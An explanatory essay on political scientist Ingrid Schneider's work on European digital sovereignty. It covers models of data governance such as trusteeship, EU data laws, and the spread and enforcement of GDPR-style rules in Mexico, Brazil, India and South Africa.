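# Ingrid Schneider on digital and technological sovereignty for Europe

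## Schneider's work and the meanings of digital sovereignty

Digital sovereignty is the ability of a state, an economy or a person to decide for itself how digital technology and data are used. *Searching for European Alternatives* (2026), a paper on the politics of software adoption, traces the idea to the late 1990s. The idea has since become central to European politics, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the pursuit of "tech sovereignty" as one of the European Union's most striking policy priorities. Technological sovereignty is a narrower term for the ability to make, or reliably obtain, key technologies such as chips, cloud services and AI models.

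Ingrid Schneider, a political scientist, has been a professor in the Department of Informatics at the University of Hamburg since 2022. Schneider's earlier work was mostly on medicine and patents. The University of Hamburg's staff page, *Prof. Dr. Ingrid Schneider*, lists a doctoral thesis on the foetus as a medical resource and a seat on a German parliamentary commission on medical law and ethics. From 2002 to 2016 Schneider worked at a Hamburg centre for biotechnology in technology assessment, the study of what new technologies do to society. A second thesis, in 2010, was on the influence of parliaments and civil society on the European patent system. Schneider moved to informatics in 2017, and a co-edited book, *The Politics of Big Data*, followed a year later. The new subject is closely related to patents, because a patent is an exclusive right over knowledge and one of the main disputes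 about the data economy is whether anyone should hold a similar right over data.

Five of Schneider's texts matter most here. *Democratic Governance of Digital Platforms and Artificial Intelligence* (Schneider, 2020), published in July 2020 in the electronic democracy journal *JeDEM*, compares how China, the US, the EU and Mexico govern large platforms. *Digital Sovereignty and Governance in the Data Economy*, a 2023 book chapter, examines data trusteeship, in which an independent intermediary manages data on behalf of the people or bodies it comes from. *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty* (Schneider, 2025), a February 2025 policy paper for IE University in Spain, urges the EU to build alliances. Schneider also wrote a German-language chapter on the geopolitical struggle for digital sovereignty in *Freiheit in digitalen Infrastrukturen*, edited by Friedewald, Roßnagel and colleagues (2025).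 A three-page essay for the Körber Foundation, also from 2025, discusses a "Non-Aligned Technologies Movement", a proposed alliance of Europe and countries of the Global South against dependence on both US and Chinese technology.

The German chapter includes revised parts of the policy paper, so neither is independent support for the other. The EU co-funded the research behind the 2020 article and the German chapter, which is relevant because both discuss whether the EU offers other countries a model.

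### Three meanings

Neither the policy paper nor the German chapter formally defines digital sovereignty, although both have the term in their titles. In the editors' introduction to the German volume, Friedewald and colleagues cite a common definition of it as the sum of all the abilities and opportunities that individuals and institutions have to play their roles in the digital world independently and securely. Schneider comes closest to a definition in 2020, when she writes that Europe wants "to be capable of self-determination in the digital space". This covers the EU as a political actor but leaves out companies and citizens.

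Schneider uses the term "digital sovereignty" in three senses. Applied to a state (or to the EU acting like one), it means freedom from the power of foreign companies and governments. Schneider illustrates this with a 2014 remark by Arnaud Montebourg, then France's economy minister: "We don't want to be a digital colony of US Internet giants." The same article raises a more practical concern, that when a cloud provider stores citizens' data in another country, the data come under that country's law.

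The economic meaning concerns who earns money from data. A country's citizens, companies and organisations produce data that are now a major economic resource. Currently, the platform that collects the data also controls them and takes the profit. Schneider credits this point to a 2019 paper by Annegret Bendiek and Martin Schallbruch for the Berlin foreign policy institute SWP.

For individuals, sovereignty means the right to decide what happens to their own data, which German lawyers call informational self-determination. Schneider's main example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, in force since 2018. It gives people the right to get information about their data and to have it corrected or deleted. EU law also lets them demand that a search engine remove links to outdated or false information that harms their reputation.

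Two other German political scientists, Julia Pohle and Thorsten Thiel, had already divided the debate in much this way in 2020, according to whether a claim concerns the autonomy of states, economies or individual users. Neither of Schneider's 2025 texts sets out the three categories as a scheme.

### Who controls data in the US, China and the EU

Schneider reduces the differences between the three powers to who controls data, while admitting that this simplifies. In the US private firms do, in China the government does, and the EU wants individuals to, on the basis of fundamental rights. Some newer EU laws also treat data as a public good that others should be able to use. The 2020 article had a fourth model, Mexico's, which followed the US in business and Europe in data protection. In the 2025 texts, Mexico is one of several countries that respond to the three big models.

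Schneider acknowledges that venture capital, university research, public money for key innovations and loose rules help US start-ups turn ideas into products quickly, but she objects to the market concentration that follows. According to the 2020 article, a platform becomes more useful to each person as others join it, which is why so many people stay on WhatsApp when they could use Signal. More users also bring more data, which makes it easier to beat rivals, and a company that offers several connected services is harder to leave. The article cites UN trade figures from 2019, when Google had about 90 percent of internet searches and Facebook had two-thirds of the social media market. The US and China together had 90 percent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms, and Europe had 4 percent.

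A company in that position also makes rules, such as which product appears first in a search and which video comes next. Schneider builds on scholars including Nick Srnicek, who holds that platform owners control "the rules of the game", and Julie Cohen, who argues that US platforms are reshaping legal institutions in their own interests. The policy paper only raises the question of whether platforms are rule-makers or rule-takers. In the German chapter, Schneider answers that they act as regulators in practice, through their business models, algorithms and service design. If so, a government that declines to regulate leaves regulation to companies that voters cannot remove.

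The evidence that platforms have market power is stronger than the evidence that they make rules, because market shares are easy to measure, while the claim that platforms now regulate behaviour rests largely on theory. States can also still overrule platforms. Schneider reports in the same article that by 2020 the European Commission had fined Google in three competition cases, including one fine of €4.3 billion.

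Schneider's material also fits poorly with the label "laissez-faire". US intelligence agencies have had access to data that the platforms collect. Under President Biden, the government began subsidising chip production heavily, and the heads of the big technology companies drew close to President Trump at the start of his second term. This makes the problem worse for Europeans, who then depend on a foreign government as well as on foreign firms.

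Schneider judges China's model more harshly, but again makes concessions. The state protected its technology companies with subsidies, tax breaks and the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, and Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent grew large under this protection. Schneider calls the approach effective in advancing digital change and notes that life has become very convenient for citizens who conform. Chinese firms also innovate in response to markets, from which Schneider draws the uncomfortable conclusion that technological progress does not require political freedom. Beijing has also shown that it can restrain its largest technology companies. It moved against Jack Ma's Ant Group in 2020 and imposed a large competition fine on Alibaba in 2021.

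Schneider weighs all this against the harm to people's rights. China's cybersecurity and data security laws help the authorities monitor what people do online, control the flow of data and censor dissent. The official doctrine of "cyber sovereignty" strengthens the state's power over individuals by keeping data inside China, where the law allows the state to access it.

In 2020 Schneider relied heavily on the social credit system, a plan to score every citizen for good and bad behaviour that was then still in local trials. The article's firmer evidence comes from a Chinese government agency, which said that by the end of 2018 the authorities had stopped people from buying flights 17.5 million times. The 2025 texts put more weight on the laws and the firewall. The German chapter also leaves open whether growth and convenient services will keep the population loyal, given the country's property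 bubbles and youth unemployment.

China's example is limited evidence against protectionism in Europe, because China's combining industrial self-sufficiency with censorship does not prove that one requires the other. A democracy could subsidise its own cloud providers and shut out foreign ones without reading anyone's messages. Schneider's better argument against Europe acting alone does not depend on China's censorship. The policy paper advises the EU to aim for technological sovereignty that it shares with its allies, on the ground that the EU is more secure when like-minded countries are less open to pressure and cyberattack.

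Another meaning of digital sovereignty is the Third Way, the EU's claim to a model of digital governance based on rights, distinct from the market-led US model and the state-led Chinese one. The phrase had already appeared in the title of the SWP paper by Bendiek and Schallbruch before Schneider used it. The 2020 article develops the idea using the work of the German government's Data Ethics Commission, which wanted digital strategy to serve human dignity, privacy, democracy and solidarity as well as competitiveness. In 2025 Schneider argued that China appears to have brought its technology companies under control, and that if the EU cannot do the same by democratic means, people will conclude that only authoritarian governments or the companies themselves can run the digital economy.

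Schneider uses the work of the legal scholar Anu Bradford to answer the usual objection that strict rules are the reason Europe has so few large technology firms. Bradford puts more of the blame on Europe's fragmented digital market and its shortage of risk capital. Mario Draghi has prolonged the dispute with his 2024 report on EU competitiveness, in which he called for simpler rules as well as more investment. The policy paper reports a suspicion that the EU may begin to imitate the US.

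Friedewald and colleagues, who edited the German volume, raise a more awkward problem for the Third Way. They argue that large digital services must process personal data to work and so cannot adjust to each user's wishes, which leaves individuals able only to accept or refuse digital life as a whole. In their view, the GDPR does little about this because it regulates single acts of data processing and ignores the power of the infrastructure around them. Schneider had similarly observed in 2020 that people who refuse certain platforms exclude themselves from important parts of social and economic life. Individual control is therefore more an aim of the EU model than a description of it, which helps to explain Schneider's interest in trustees who would act for many people at once.

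### Is the term too vague to guide policy?

Many researchers complain that digital sovereignty can mean almost anything. *Technological Perspective on Digital Sovereignty* (2024), a German-language report, cites a 2023 analysis by Lambach and Oppermann of 63 publications from Germany alone. They found seven narratives about what digital sovereignty is for: prosperity, security, the European way of life, the modern state, data protection, consumer protection and democratic empowerment. Definitions vary just as much. *Digital Sovereignty Strategies for Every Nation* (2023) defines it as a state's supreme authority over all its digital assets, including the supply chain. *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (2026) criticises the focus on states and extends the term to any individual, community, organisation or nation that can make and enforce its own choices about digital systems and escape harmful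 dependencies.

Some also suspect that the vagueness is useful. *The Treachery of Images in the Digital Sovereignty Debate* (2020) quotes a critic who accuses the EU's supporters of digital sovereignty of switching "breezily between two definitions". One definition is citizens' control over their own data, which sounds attractive and can make an industrial policy that has little to do with citizens more appealing.

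The charge partly applies to Schneider. The 2020 article introduces digital sovereignty as a keyword for individuals and for states in a single sentence, without discussing whether the two might conflict. In the policy paper, Schneider writes that an industrial programme, "Made in China 2025", has strengthened China's "technological sovereignty". This is a fair use of the term, but it shows that the term does not imply a commitment to rights. In Schneider's work, only the list of democratic principles distinguishes the European goal from the Chinese one.

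*Technological Perspective on Digital Sovereignty* adopts a precise definition from a 2018 German government summit, which requires a state or organisation to have full control over the data it stores and processes and to decide independently who may access it. An official buying cloud services could apply this definition. It is precise because it leaves out individuals, and its sentence on control and access does not mention who makes the chips.

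The objection matters less for Schneider's actual proposals. One can decide whether a trustee should manage health data, or whether a regulator has enough staff, without using the word "sovereignty". The vagueness does harm when the meanings conflict and somebody has to choose between them. Suppose a European company built a successful search engine and profiled its users as closely as Google does. That would give the European economy some sovereignty but none to the users. Schneider's principles count against such a company because they include rights as well as competitiveness, but a ministry that had promised only "digital sovereignty" could fund it and claim to have kept its promise.

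## Who should control data: owners, the state, a commons or a trustee

Schneider's most detailed account of who should decide about data is the 2023 chapter *Digital Sovereignty and Governance in the Data Economy*. It compares four ways of governing data, all of them alternatives to how the big platforms do business now. Schneider had already examined the four in German in APuZ (2019), a politics magazine from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb).

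In *Data value and just distribution of benefits and risks*, a 2021 paper for the Indian organisation IT for Change, Schneider describes the current arrangement as an unequal bargain. Most large consumer platforms charge their users nothing and earn their money from advertisers. They turn what users do into digital profiles, which advertisers use to choose whom to reach. Network effects, which make a service more attractive as more people use it, add to a platform's power. A user who dislikes the terms can only leave, and losing one user has little effect on a platform with a billion.

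The law does little to correct this, since nobody formally owns the data. At the roundtable for which Schneider wrote the paper, Bruno Carballa Smichowski, a researcher at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, argued that without legal ownership, whoever collects the data "owns" it in practice (Korjan and Narayan, *Socializing Data Value*, 2021). Companies secure this control with terms of use that people accept in one click, and database copyright helps them keep others out.

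### Should anyone own data?

One response is to create a legal owner. In 2017 the European Commission floated a "data producer's right", according to Open Future's *The argument against property rights in data*. It would have been an exclusive right over raw, machine-generated data, modelled on the right that EU law already gives to the makers of databases. The first part of the 2023 chapter discusses scholars' proposals for a new intellectual property right in data. The case for such a right is that people cannot trade data fairly when nobody knows who is entitled to sell it. Korjan and Narayan list the lack of ownership rights among the reasons fair data markets have not emerged.

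Schneider rejects property rights in data in the chapter subtitled "Data Trusteeship Instead of Property Rights on Data", for reasons given in the APuZ article. Traditional German civil law recognises property only in physical things. Data are also "non-rival", meaning that any number of people can use the same data at once without using them up, whereas too many cows will ruin a shared pasture. Trade secret law and copyright already protect some data. Schneider thinks the real dispute is over who may access data and decide how they are used, which the law can settle without creating an owner.

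Open Future adds that a new property right would strengthen existing monopolies. In an invented example, a fitness tracker records its wearer's pulse and sleep. The readings come from the wearer's body, but the manufacturer designed the sensor and stores the results. If the law treated the manufacturer as the data's producer, it would turn the company's practical control into a legal right. If the law made the wearer the owner, the company could require the wearer to transfer that right in its terms of use, and most people would click "agree".

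Ownership might not even protect privacy. Jentzsch (2018), in *Dateneigentum*, warns that it could encourage people to reveal more about themselves to get a "good deal", and says that insurance technology and telematics businesses already push them to do so. An insurer might offer a discount to customers who share their tracker readings, and once enough healthy people accept, anyone who refuses seems to have something to hide.

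EU law has since moved in the direction Schneider preferred. The Data Act obliges manufacturers of connected devices to share data with the devices' users, according to the European Commission's (2025) plan to amend the law. The tracker's wearer can therefore demand the readings without owning them. This is good evidence that access to data does not require ownership, although a right to the readings does not address who earns money from them.

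### Selling data, nationalising them or sharing them

Schneider treats the four models as ideal types and expects real arrangements to mix them. In the APuZ article, she asks whether each model lets people keep control over their own data, which is the individual meaning of digital sovereignty, and whether it lets the data serve the common good as well as business.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier would treat data as a private good that people sell. A digital record would tie each piece of data to the person it came from, and anyone who used it would automatically pay that person a small sum. People would set their own prices, and the state would enforce the rules. Lanier argues that people create the value that companies now collect. Online translation services, for instance, depend on the earlier work of human translators, but no company records that work on its balance sheet.

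Schneider approves of recognising that contribution but finds the model inadequate. Opening a single website can connect the visitor to between 50 and 100 outside domains, too many for anyone to negotiate with. Software could negotiate for users, at a high cost, but the platform would still be the stronger party. The payments would also be tiny, because data gain most of their value when someone combines and analyses them. Schneider cites a 2018 newspaper calculation that sharing out all of Facebook's revenue would give each user about €8 a year, and Google's about €150, before deducting the cost of running the services. Those figures are old, but higher revenues would still leave the platforms with more bargaining power.

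The risk falls mainly on people with little money, who have the most reason to sell. Someone who wears a tracker might sell their sleep data to an insurer for a few euros and later pay a higher premium. The payment system would also have to log every use of everyone's data, and Schneider calls this a surveillance network of Orwellian proportions.

Lanier's underlying question is still open. *Data value and data governance* (2026) lists "attributing data rights on the basis of how data value is formed" among the challenges for policy. If the value comes from combining many people's data, that principle favours groups over individual sellers, but it could equally favour the companies, which can argue that they do the combining.

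The writer Evgeny Morozov wants to take data out of the market and make them a public good. All citizens would co-own a national or European data fund, and companies that built services on it would pay a share of their profits. Public bodies would use anonymised data to improve services such as bus timetables. In the tracker example, the readings would go into a public database, where a city could see in which districts people exercise least and a start-up could use the same data as a large company. The wearers would receive no payment but would benefit as citizens.

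Schneider likes that Morozov's model would give smaller firms equal access to data and help socially useful research. But Schneider describes it as a nationalisation of data and doubts whether people could still refuse to take part. If they had to agree to every possible use in advance, data protection would be weaker than it is now. A government could also use the database for surveillance and repression, so people would have to trust every future government not to do so. Morozov does not explain whether cities, states or the EU would run the fund, or whether a constitution would allow the state to take over data that companies already hold.

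Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel Prize in economics, studied communities that manage forests and pastures without selling them or handing them to the state. Successful ones had clear boundaries, let members help make the rules, monitored use and started with mild penalties. These are four of her eight principles. Schneider thinks at least some of them could work for data, and points to Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap as existing digital commons. The wearers of a tracker could form a cooperative, vote on which researchers may use their readings and negotiate with the manufacturer as a group. They would share any income and the consequences of any bad decisions.

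This model gives people the most direct say, and a group can bargain harder than its members can separately. But Ostrom's first principle, clear boundaries, is hard to apply because it is unclear who belongs to a data community. Sleep readings, for example, may reveal something about a partner who never joined. A large community also needs representatives, and Schneider finds nothing in the model about how members would choose and control them. *Embedding European values in data governance* argues that resistance to intrusive data collection has largely consisted of grassroots activism that is unlikely to grow into a stable system. It therefore advocates public data commons, a mixture of Ostrom's idea and Morozov's.

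### Handing control to a trustee

In a data trusteeship, an independent body makes decisions about people's data on their behalf. Schneider takes the model from David Winickoff, who developed it for biobanks, which store tissue, blood and DNA for research. Donors transfer their right to decide about the samples and related data to a charitable trust, which must look after both and control their use. Donors advise the trust through committees, and an ethics board provides a further check.

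The wearer of the tracker would tell a trustee, just once, that universities may use the readings but insurers may not. The trustee would then deal with each request, and the wearer could withdraw the mandate at any time. The 2021 paper describes personal information management systems, which are software for this purpose. Some only handle logins or store data locally, while others manage a person's data more or less completely and exercise legal rights, such as the right to deletion, on that person's behalf.

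Schneider finds trusteeship promising because it spares people constant decisions while leaving them some control. It avoids both the haggling in Lanier's market and the compulsion in Morozov's fund. According to bpb's *M 04.06 Daten-Treuhandschaft*, a teaching sheet based on Schneider's 2019 texts, it would also be fairly cheap to introduce, because companies would go on collecting, processing and selling data. The trustee would only control how the data is used. This makes trusteeship the most practical of the four models but a modest one, since the tracker's manufacturer would keep its business.

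Schneider's support for data trusteeship has grown, with reservations. In 2019 Schneider thought none of the models was ready for immediate use, but wrote in a 2023 chapter that trusteeship "seems to be emerging as a promising implementation model", and examined initiatives in several countries as well as pitfalls. The University of Hamburg also lists a 2024 chapter by Schneider, *Data Stewardship by Data Trusts*, with a subtitle that describes trusts as a promising model but ends in a question mark.

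The APuZ article had already set out the main difficulties. Schneider asks who will stop a trustee from pursuing its own interests or giving in to a government or a company. It is also unclear which public body should authorise a trustee when data cross borders, and how people in different countries could take part in its decisions. German data protection authorities have drawn up strict conditions for trustees of donors' data. Such a trustee must be legally and financially independent, take no instructions, keep data confidential and work only for the common good.

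These conditions make trustees hard to fund, because a trustee that may not profit from data needs another source of money. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *On regulation for data trusts* finds it unclear why anyone would set up a strictly neutral trust, and argues that excessive neutrality rules make alternatives to the platforms less likely. It considers that several trusts that are not strictly neutral appear trustworthy, and that the business model matters less than whether a trust stores data centrally and whether people have to use it. Schneider concedes that the financing of all these models needs more work. Public funding would be one option, but a trustee that depends on a government grant is not fully independent either.

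Another difficulty is that people want trustees for different reasons. In *Designing Data Trustees*, Specht-Riemenschneider and Kerber recommend tailoring the approach to each trustee's purpose. A biobank's trustee exists so that researchers can use more data, whereas many people would want a trustee between themselves and Facebook so that the company uses less. Much of the political interest is in increasing data use. For example, Germany's research ministry commissioned the 2025 study by Kreutzer, Heimer and colleagues, *Datentreuhänder als Schlüssel zum Datenteilen* ("Data trustees as the key to data sharing"). *Can we trust trust-based data governance models* notes the hope that protection will make citizens more willing to share, and warns that data trusts in particular may have far-reaching consequences.

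Jörg Pohle (2022), in *Datenschutz*, denies that trustees are a means of protecting fundamental rights. The essay's title contrasts data protection under the rule of law with "neoliberal responsibilisation", or making individuals responsible for protecting themselves. This objection is strong against trustees as a substitute for regulation, but weaker against Schneider, who also wants strong state regulation and suggests that consumer organisations and data protection authorities could represent people who are hard to organise.

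### The Data Governance Act and its record

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 is the closest European law to Schneider's proposal. It regulates "data intermediation services", which connect people or companies that have data with others who want to use it. An intermediary must notify a national authority before it starts and run the service through a separate legal entity, and it may not use the data for its own purposes. If it serves individuals, it must also act in their best interest.

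This answers part of Schneider's question about who guards the guardians, because a public authority supervises the intermediary. But much of Winickoff's model is missing. The Act lets an intermediary be a profit-making company, operate without an ethics board and choose to serve only businesses. Sierek (2026) finds that the Act and the German Civil Code leave substantial flexibility in the contract between a trustee and its clients, so the strength of the protection depends heavily on the contract's terms. The Act also does not oblige a platform to negotiate with an intermediary, so the unequal bargain remains largely unchanged.

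Few intermediaries have come forward. SealMetrics' *Data Intermediation Services* counts 27, against an expected 100 to 150, and attributes the shortfall to the burden of compulsory registration. The figure comes from a software vendor. It includes every kind of intermediary, so probably fewer than 27 represent individuals against platforms. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's argument suggests a different cause, that neutral intermediaries have too little to gain. If so, easing registration will not produce many more of them.

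The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the Commission proposed in November 2025, would repeal the Act and move most of its rules into the Data Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus proposal*, registration would become voluntary, and only registered firms could use the label "data intermediation services provider recognised in the Union". SealMetrics reports that intermediaries would also no longer have to be separate legal entities. That might attract large companies that can fund an intermediary from their other business, but it would bring back the conflict of interest that Schneider wants to prevent by making intermediaries independent.

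Kennedys' *Repeals effected by the Digital Omnibus Regulation proposal* treats the repeal as a consolidation of existing rules. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the changes give more control to the companies that hold data. The wider proposal supports EDRi's reading. According to Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*, public bodies could rarely demand data from companies outside emergencies, and manufacturers could more easily refuse access where trade secrets might reach countries with weak legal protection. The tracker's manufacturer would then face fewer demands from the state and have more grounds for withholding the readings, while trustees would face looser rules.

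These changes were still a proposal in July 2026. In late June, two European Parliament committees had published a joint draft report that, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026), contains new rules on data intermediation and more oversight under the Data Act. Until a final text takes effect, intermediaries must still notify the authorities and keep their services legally separate.

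## EU data protection rules in four countries, and the argument for alliances

EU data law also affects people who live outside the EU, which Anu Bradford calls the Brussels Effect. To find out how far this effect reaches, Schneider studied data protection in Mexico, Brazil, India and South Africa, and concluded that Europe needs allies as well as rules.

### Two forms of the Brussels Effect

In the de facto form, companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide. Large platforms obey EU law in the EU because they don't want to give up its 450 million consumers. A second version of the service, with weaker protection for everyone else, would be expensive to design and maintain, and data constantly cross borders, so Bradford expects companies to follow the strict European rules everywhere.

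If a Californian messaging service has users in Hamburg and Johannesburg, the GDPR protects those in Hamburg, wherever the company has its headquarters. The Brussels Effect begins when the company gives its users in Johannesburg the same protection, although EU law does not require it.

In the de jure form, other states adopt laws like the EU's. In the policy paper, Schneider follows Bradford's explanation that exporters lobby for EU-style standards so that their domestic competitors face the same rules. Schneider's German chapter defines this form more broadly as any formal adoption of EU standards, through national law or international agreement. The EU encourages such adoption with "adequacy decisions". If the Commission finds that a country protects personal data as well as the EU does, companies can send data there without further permission.

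By early 2025, 167 countries had data protection laws. The policy paper, which used an older count of 160, calls the GDPR "a global success story", but the count is weak evidence that the GDPR caused countries to adopt these laws. Two of the laws Schneider studied, Mexico's 2010 law for companies and South Africa's 2013 law, predate the GDPR, which the EU adopted in 2016. Any European influence on those two must have come from earlier rules, such as the EU's 1995 data protection directive.

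### Mexico, Brazil, India and South Africa

Schneider did the fieldwork between 2020 and 2025. It took 11 months according to the policy paper, and 12 according to the later German chapter, with three months in each country. Schneider interviewed 120 people, including officials, academics, industry experts and digital rights campaigners, attended events and studied documents. All four countries recognise privacy as a fundamental right, so Schneider examined what their governments do about it.

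Mexico regulated companies under the 2010 law and public bodies under a 2017 law modelled on the GDPR, so public bodies faced stricter rules than companies. The regulator, INAI, had about 100 staff and had been independent since 2014. In 2022 it opened 119 cases, closed 78 and imposed fines of about €2.8 million in total, mostly on media, financial and insurance companies. Many companies fought their fines in court. Others avoided Mexican rules by moving their servers to the US, which they could do because the 2020 trade agreement between the US, Mexico and Canada forbids governments from requiring local data storage.

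A constitutional reform begun by President Andrés Manuel López Obrador and completed under Claudia Sheinbaum abolished INAI and six other autonomous agencies in December 2024. The government cited efficiency and gave INAI's work to a new anti-corruption secretariat under its own control. According to the German chapter, Mexico had been close to an EU adequacy decision, which would have made data transfers from Europe easier. That prospect was evidently not enough to save INAI, and Mexico probably cannot get the decision without an independent regulator.

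Brazil passed its general data protection law, the LGPD, in 2018, after years of debate in parliament, business and civil society. The law broadly matches the GDPR. The regulator, the ANPD, started work in November 2020 and became formally independent two years later. Its staff grew from 50 in 2021 to 141 in 2024. By autumn 2024 it had received thousands of complaints but issued only seven sanctioning decisions, mostly against public bodies.

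That number understates ANPD's activity, because the agency can also order companies to stop a practice. In July 2024 it told Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about €8,000) for each day of non-compliance. In January 2025 it acted against Tools for Humanity, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, which had scanned the irises of 400,000 Brazilians in return for cryptocurrency. ANPD doubted that people who need the money can consent freely, which is close to Schneider's objection to Jaron Lanier's proposed market in personal data. Even so, a Brazilian state company is helping to test "dWallet", a service that lets citizens sell their data.

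In India, the Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, and parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023 after four drafts. The act gives people rights to see, correct and delete their data, much as the GDPR does. However, the government keeps wide access to personal data on grounds that include the "sovereignty and integrity of India", a claim to state sovereignty that reduces the sovereignty of individuals.

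Schneider could not examine how India enforces the Act, because it was not yet in force. The government published draft implementing rules in January 2025 and the final rules that November, giving companies 18 months before most of their duties begin. In the German chapter, written before the final rules, Schneider judges Indian data protection so far to be more of a façade than a serious undertaking.

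South Africa passed its law, POPIA, in 2013 but only began to enforce it in 2021. In the financial year 2022/23, its Information Regulator received 895 complaints and resolved 616 of them, or 69 percent. Schneider calls this rate remarkable, although it does not show how many people got what they asked for. The regulator issued its first fines in 2023, mainly against government bodies. It has about 90 staff and a budget of 100 million rand (€4.8 million). The highest fine it can impose is 10 million rand (less than €500,000), whereas Ireland's regulator has fined Meta €1.2 billion.

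### Laws spread faster than enforcement

Schneider finds that the GDPR has strongly influenced legislation in all four countries, but enforcement lags. Regulators lack money and trained staff, and governments have other priorities. Officials also fear expensive lawsuits and platforms' threats to leave. Schneider thinks these threats are mostly bluff, because platforms expect to find their next billions of customers in these countries. When Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X in August 2024 in a dispute over hate speech and legal representation, Elon Musk gave in within six weeks. But a supreme court in a country with 21 million X users has more power than a regulator with 90 staff.

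The study's best evidence on the de facto Brussels Effect comes from South Africa, and it counts against Bradford's argument. WhatsApp passed users' data to Facebook without letting them object, and the Information Regulator accused WhatsApp of applying one standard to Europeans and another to South Africans. The regulator first wrote to Facebook in March 2021 and issued an enforcement notice in September 2024. If the accusation is right, Meta found it practical to apply two standards in the same app, which Bradford expects companies to avoid.

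The German chapter adds that the two forms of the Brussels Effect may work against each other. As more countries pass their own data protection laws, some of them weaker than the GDPR, companies may adapt to each law and collect more data where they can. Schneider calls the evidence for this anecdotal and asks for more research.

The interviews are good evidence of how the regulators work and what hinders them, but weaker evidence of what caused the laws, because Schneider did not compare these four countries with any that had not passed such a law. Most of the people she interviewed were specialists in digital policy, and the ministers who set regulators' budgets may not share their appreciation of EU rules. The enforcement figures cannot be used to rank the countries, since they cover fines in Mexico, sanctions in Brazil and complaints in South Africa. A proper test of the de facto effect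 would compare how the same service treats users' data in several countries.

### From shared rules to alliances

Schneider concludes that the EU cannot rely on the Brussels Effect and must look for partners. All four countries want to adapt data protection to their own circumstances. In many countries, for instance, campaigners reject a "right to be forgotten" because corrupt politicians could use it to hide their past. The four countries also dislike rules that the EU sets alone, and ask for dialogue as equals. Their regulators need expertise that the EU could help provide, and their economies depend on many of the same foreign companies as Europe's.

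The policy paper therefore recommends that Europe share technological sovereignty with allies rather than seek independence. It proposes an ambassador-at-large for digital affairs, who would lead a team of digital attachés in EU delegations and combine the Commission's scattered trade, market and technology policies into one international strategy. The ambassador would also help partner countries finance infrastructure and strengthen their regulators. In a shorter version of the proposals, the Center for the Governance of Change's *Shaping the Digital Battleground* (2025), the ambassador would report jointly to the EU's commissioner for technological sovereignty and its foreign policy chief.

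Schneider also wants to strengthen Global Gateway, the EU's alternative to China's Digital Silk Road infrastructure programme. The EU planned to invest €300 billion through Global Gateway between 2021 and 2027, half of it in Africa. She recommends adding money for AI and semiconductors and linking the projects to help with rule-making in the partner countries.

Schneider credits most of these ideas to others in the policy paper's endnotes. The idea of shared technological sovereignty comes from a 2022 paper by Julian Ringhof and José Ignacio Torreblanca for the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank. The proposals for the ambassador and the attachés come from a 2024 ECFR paper by Torreblanca and Giorgos Vergi. Stephanie Hofmann and Patryk Pawlak at the Carnegie Endowment proposed an alternative version of the ambassador's post, a special envoy who would act as the EU's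 "storyteller in chief". For the regulatory side of Global Gateway, Schneider cites a working paper by Tanja Börzel and colleagues. Schneider adds evidence from countries that the EU would have to win over.

The evidence supports some of the proposals better than others. European money and training could plausibly help South Africa's regulator, which is short of staff and funds. They would not have saved INAI, whose staff Schneider describes as dedicated, because Mexico's leaders wanted to abolish it.

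### A Non-Aligned Technologies Movement

Later in 2025, Schneider made a more ambitious proposal in *Building a Non-Aligned Technologies Movement*. The essay marks 70 years since the Bandung Conference, where 29 African and Asian countries opposed the bloc politics of the Cold War. In the movement she proposes, countries in Europe and the Global South could still work with the US and China but would not fully align with either.

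The movement would have four aims:

- to reclaim digital sovereignty through local control of data, algorithms and infrastructure;
- to resist "technological imperialism" with open and inclusive standards that let different systems work together;
- to promote cooperation on technology, skills and governance among countries of the Global South, and between them and Europe;
- to let countries choose among several technology partners, so that they do not depend on any single power or platform.

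Most of this concerns the sovereignty of states and economies, although Schneider also mentions individual autonomy. In practice, governments would set up forums to compare their regulations and help one another enforce them. They would invest in open-source software and local research, and favour small AI models for particular sectors over ever larger general ones. Schneider tells Europeans that such a partnership requires "a willingness to share power and resources".

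The name predates Schneider's essay. Ulises Mejias, who writes on "data colonialism", called for a "Non-Aligned Tech Movement" in a 2020 Al Jazeera article listed on the University of Melbourne's *Ulises Ali Mejías* page. A group with that name already exists, and members describe their thinking in *Re-networking digital infrastructure*, published by 4S, an association of scholars who study science and technology. The Berkman Klein Center's *Re-networking digital infrastructure* (2025) names the academics Nick Couldry and Paola Ricaurte as members. Schneider's version gives governments a much larger role and includes Europe from the start. Europe is an awkward member because several of its states still held colonies at the time of the Bandung Conference. Schneider asks Europeans to acknowledge that history and give up "paternalistic or extractive approaches".

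### Do the partners want the same things?

An alliance needs some common purpose, and Schneider's own fieldwork gives reason to doubt that there is one. The German chapter lists India and Mexico among the "like-minded" countries with which the EU should ally itself, but a few pages earlier it describes India's data protection as a façade and reports the end of Mexico's INAI.

The countries also have different ideas of sovereignty. According to Bot Populi's *Whither digital economy*, the debate in India has been mostly about software developed at home, and in Brazil about regulating foreign platforms. India promotes a "Fourth Way" based on digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for identity, payments and other services. Brazil, India and South Africa belong to BRICS, along with China and Russia, while Mexico's economy is closely tied to the US.

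Some people in the Global South regard EU rules as part of the problem. *Chile's 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment* cites research that describes two kinds of digital colonialism in Chile, a technological kind that comes mainly from US companies and a regulatory kind. Chile drafted its data protection law in direct consultation with EU officials. The paper interprets Chile's amendment on neurotechnology (devices that read or influence the brain) as an attempt at a "reverse Brussels Effect", in which a smaller country sets the precedent.

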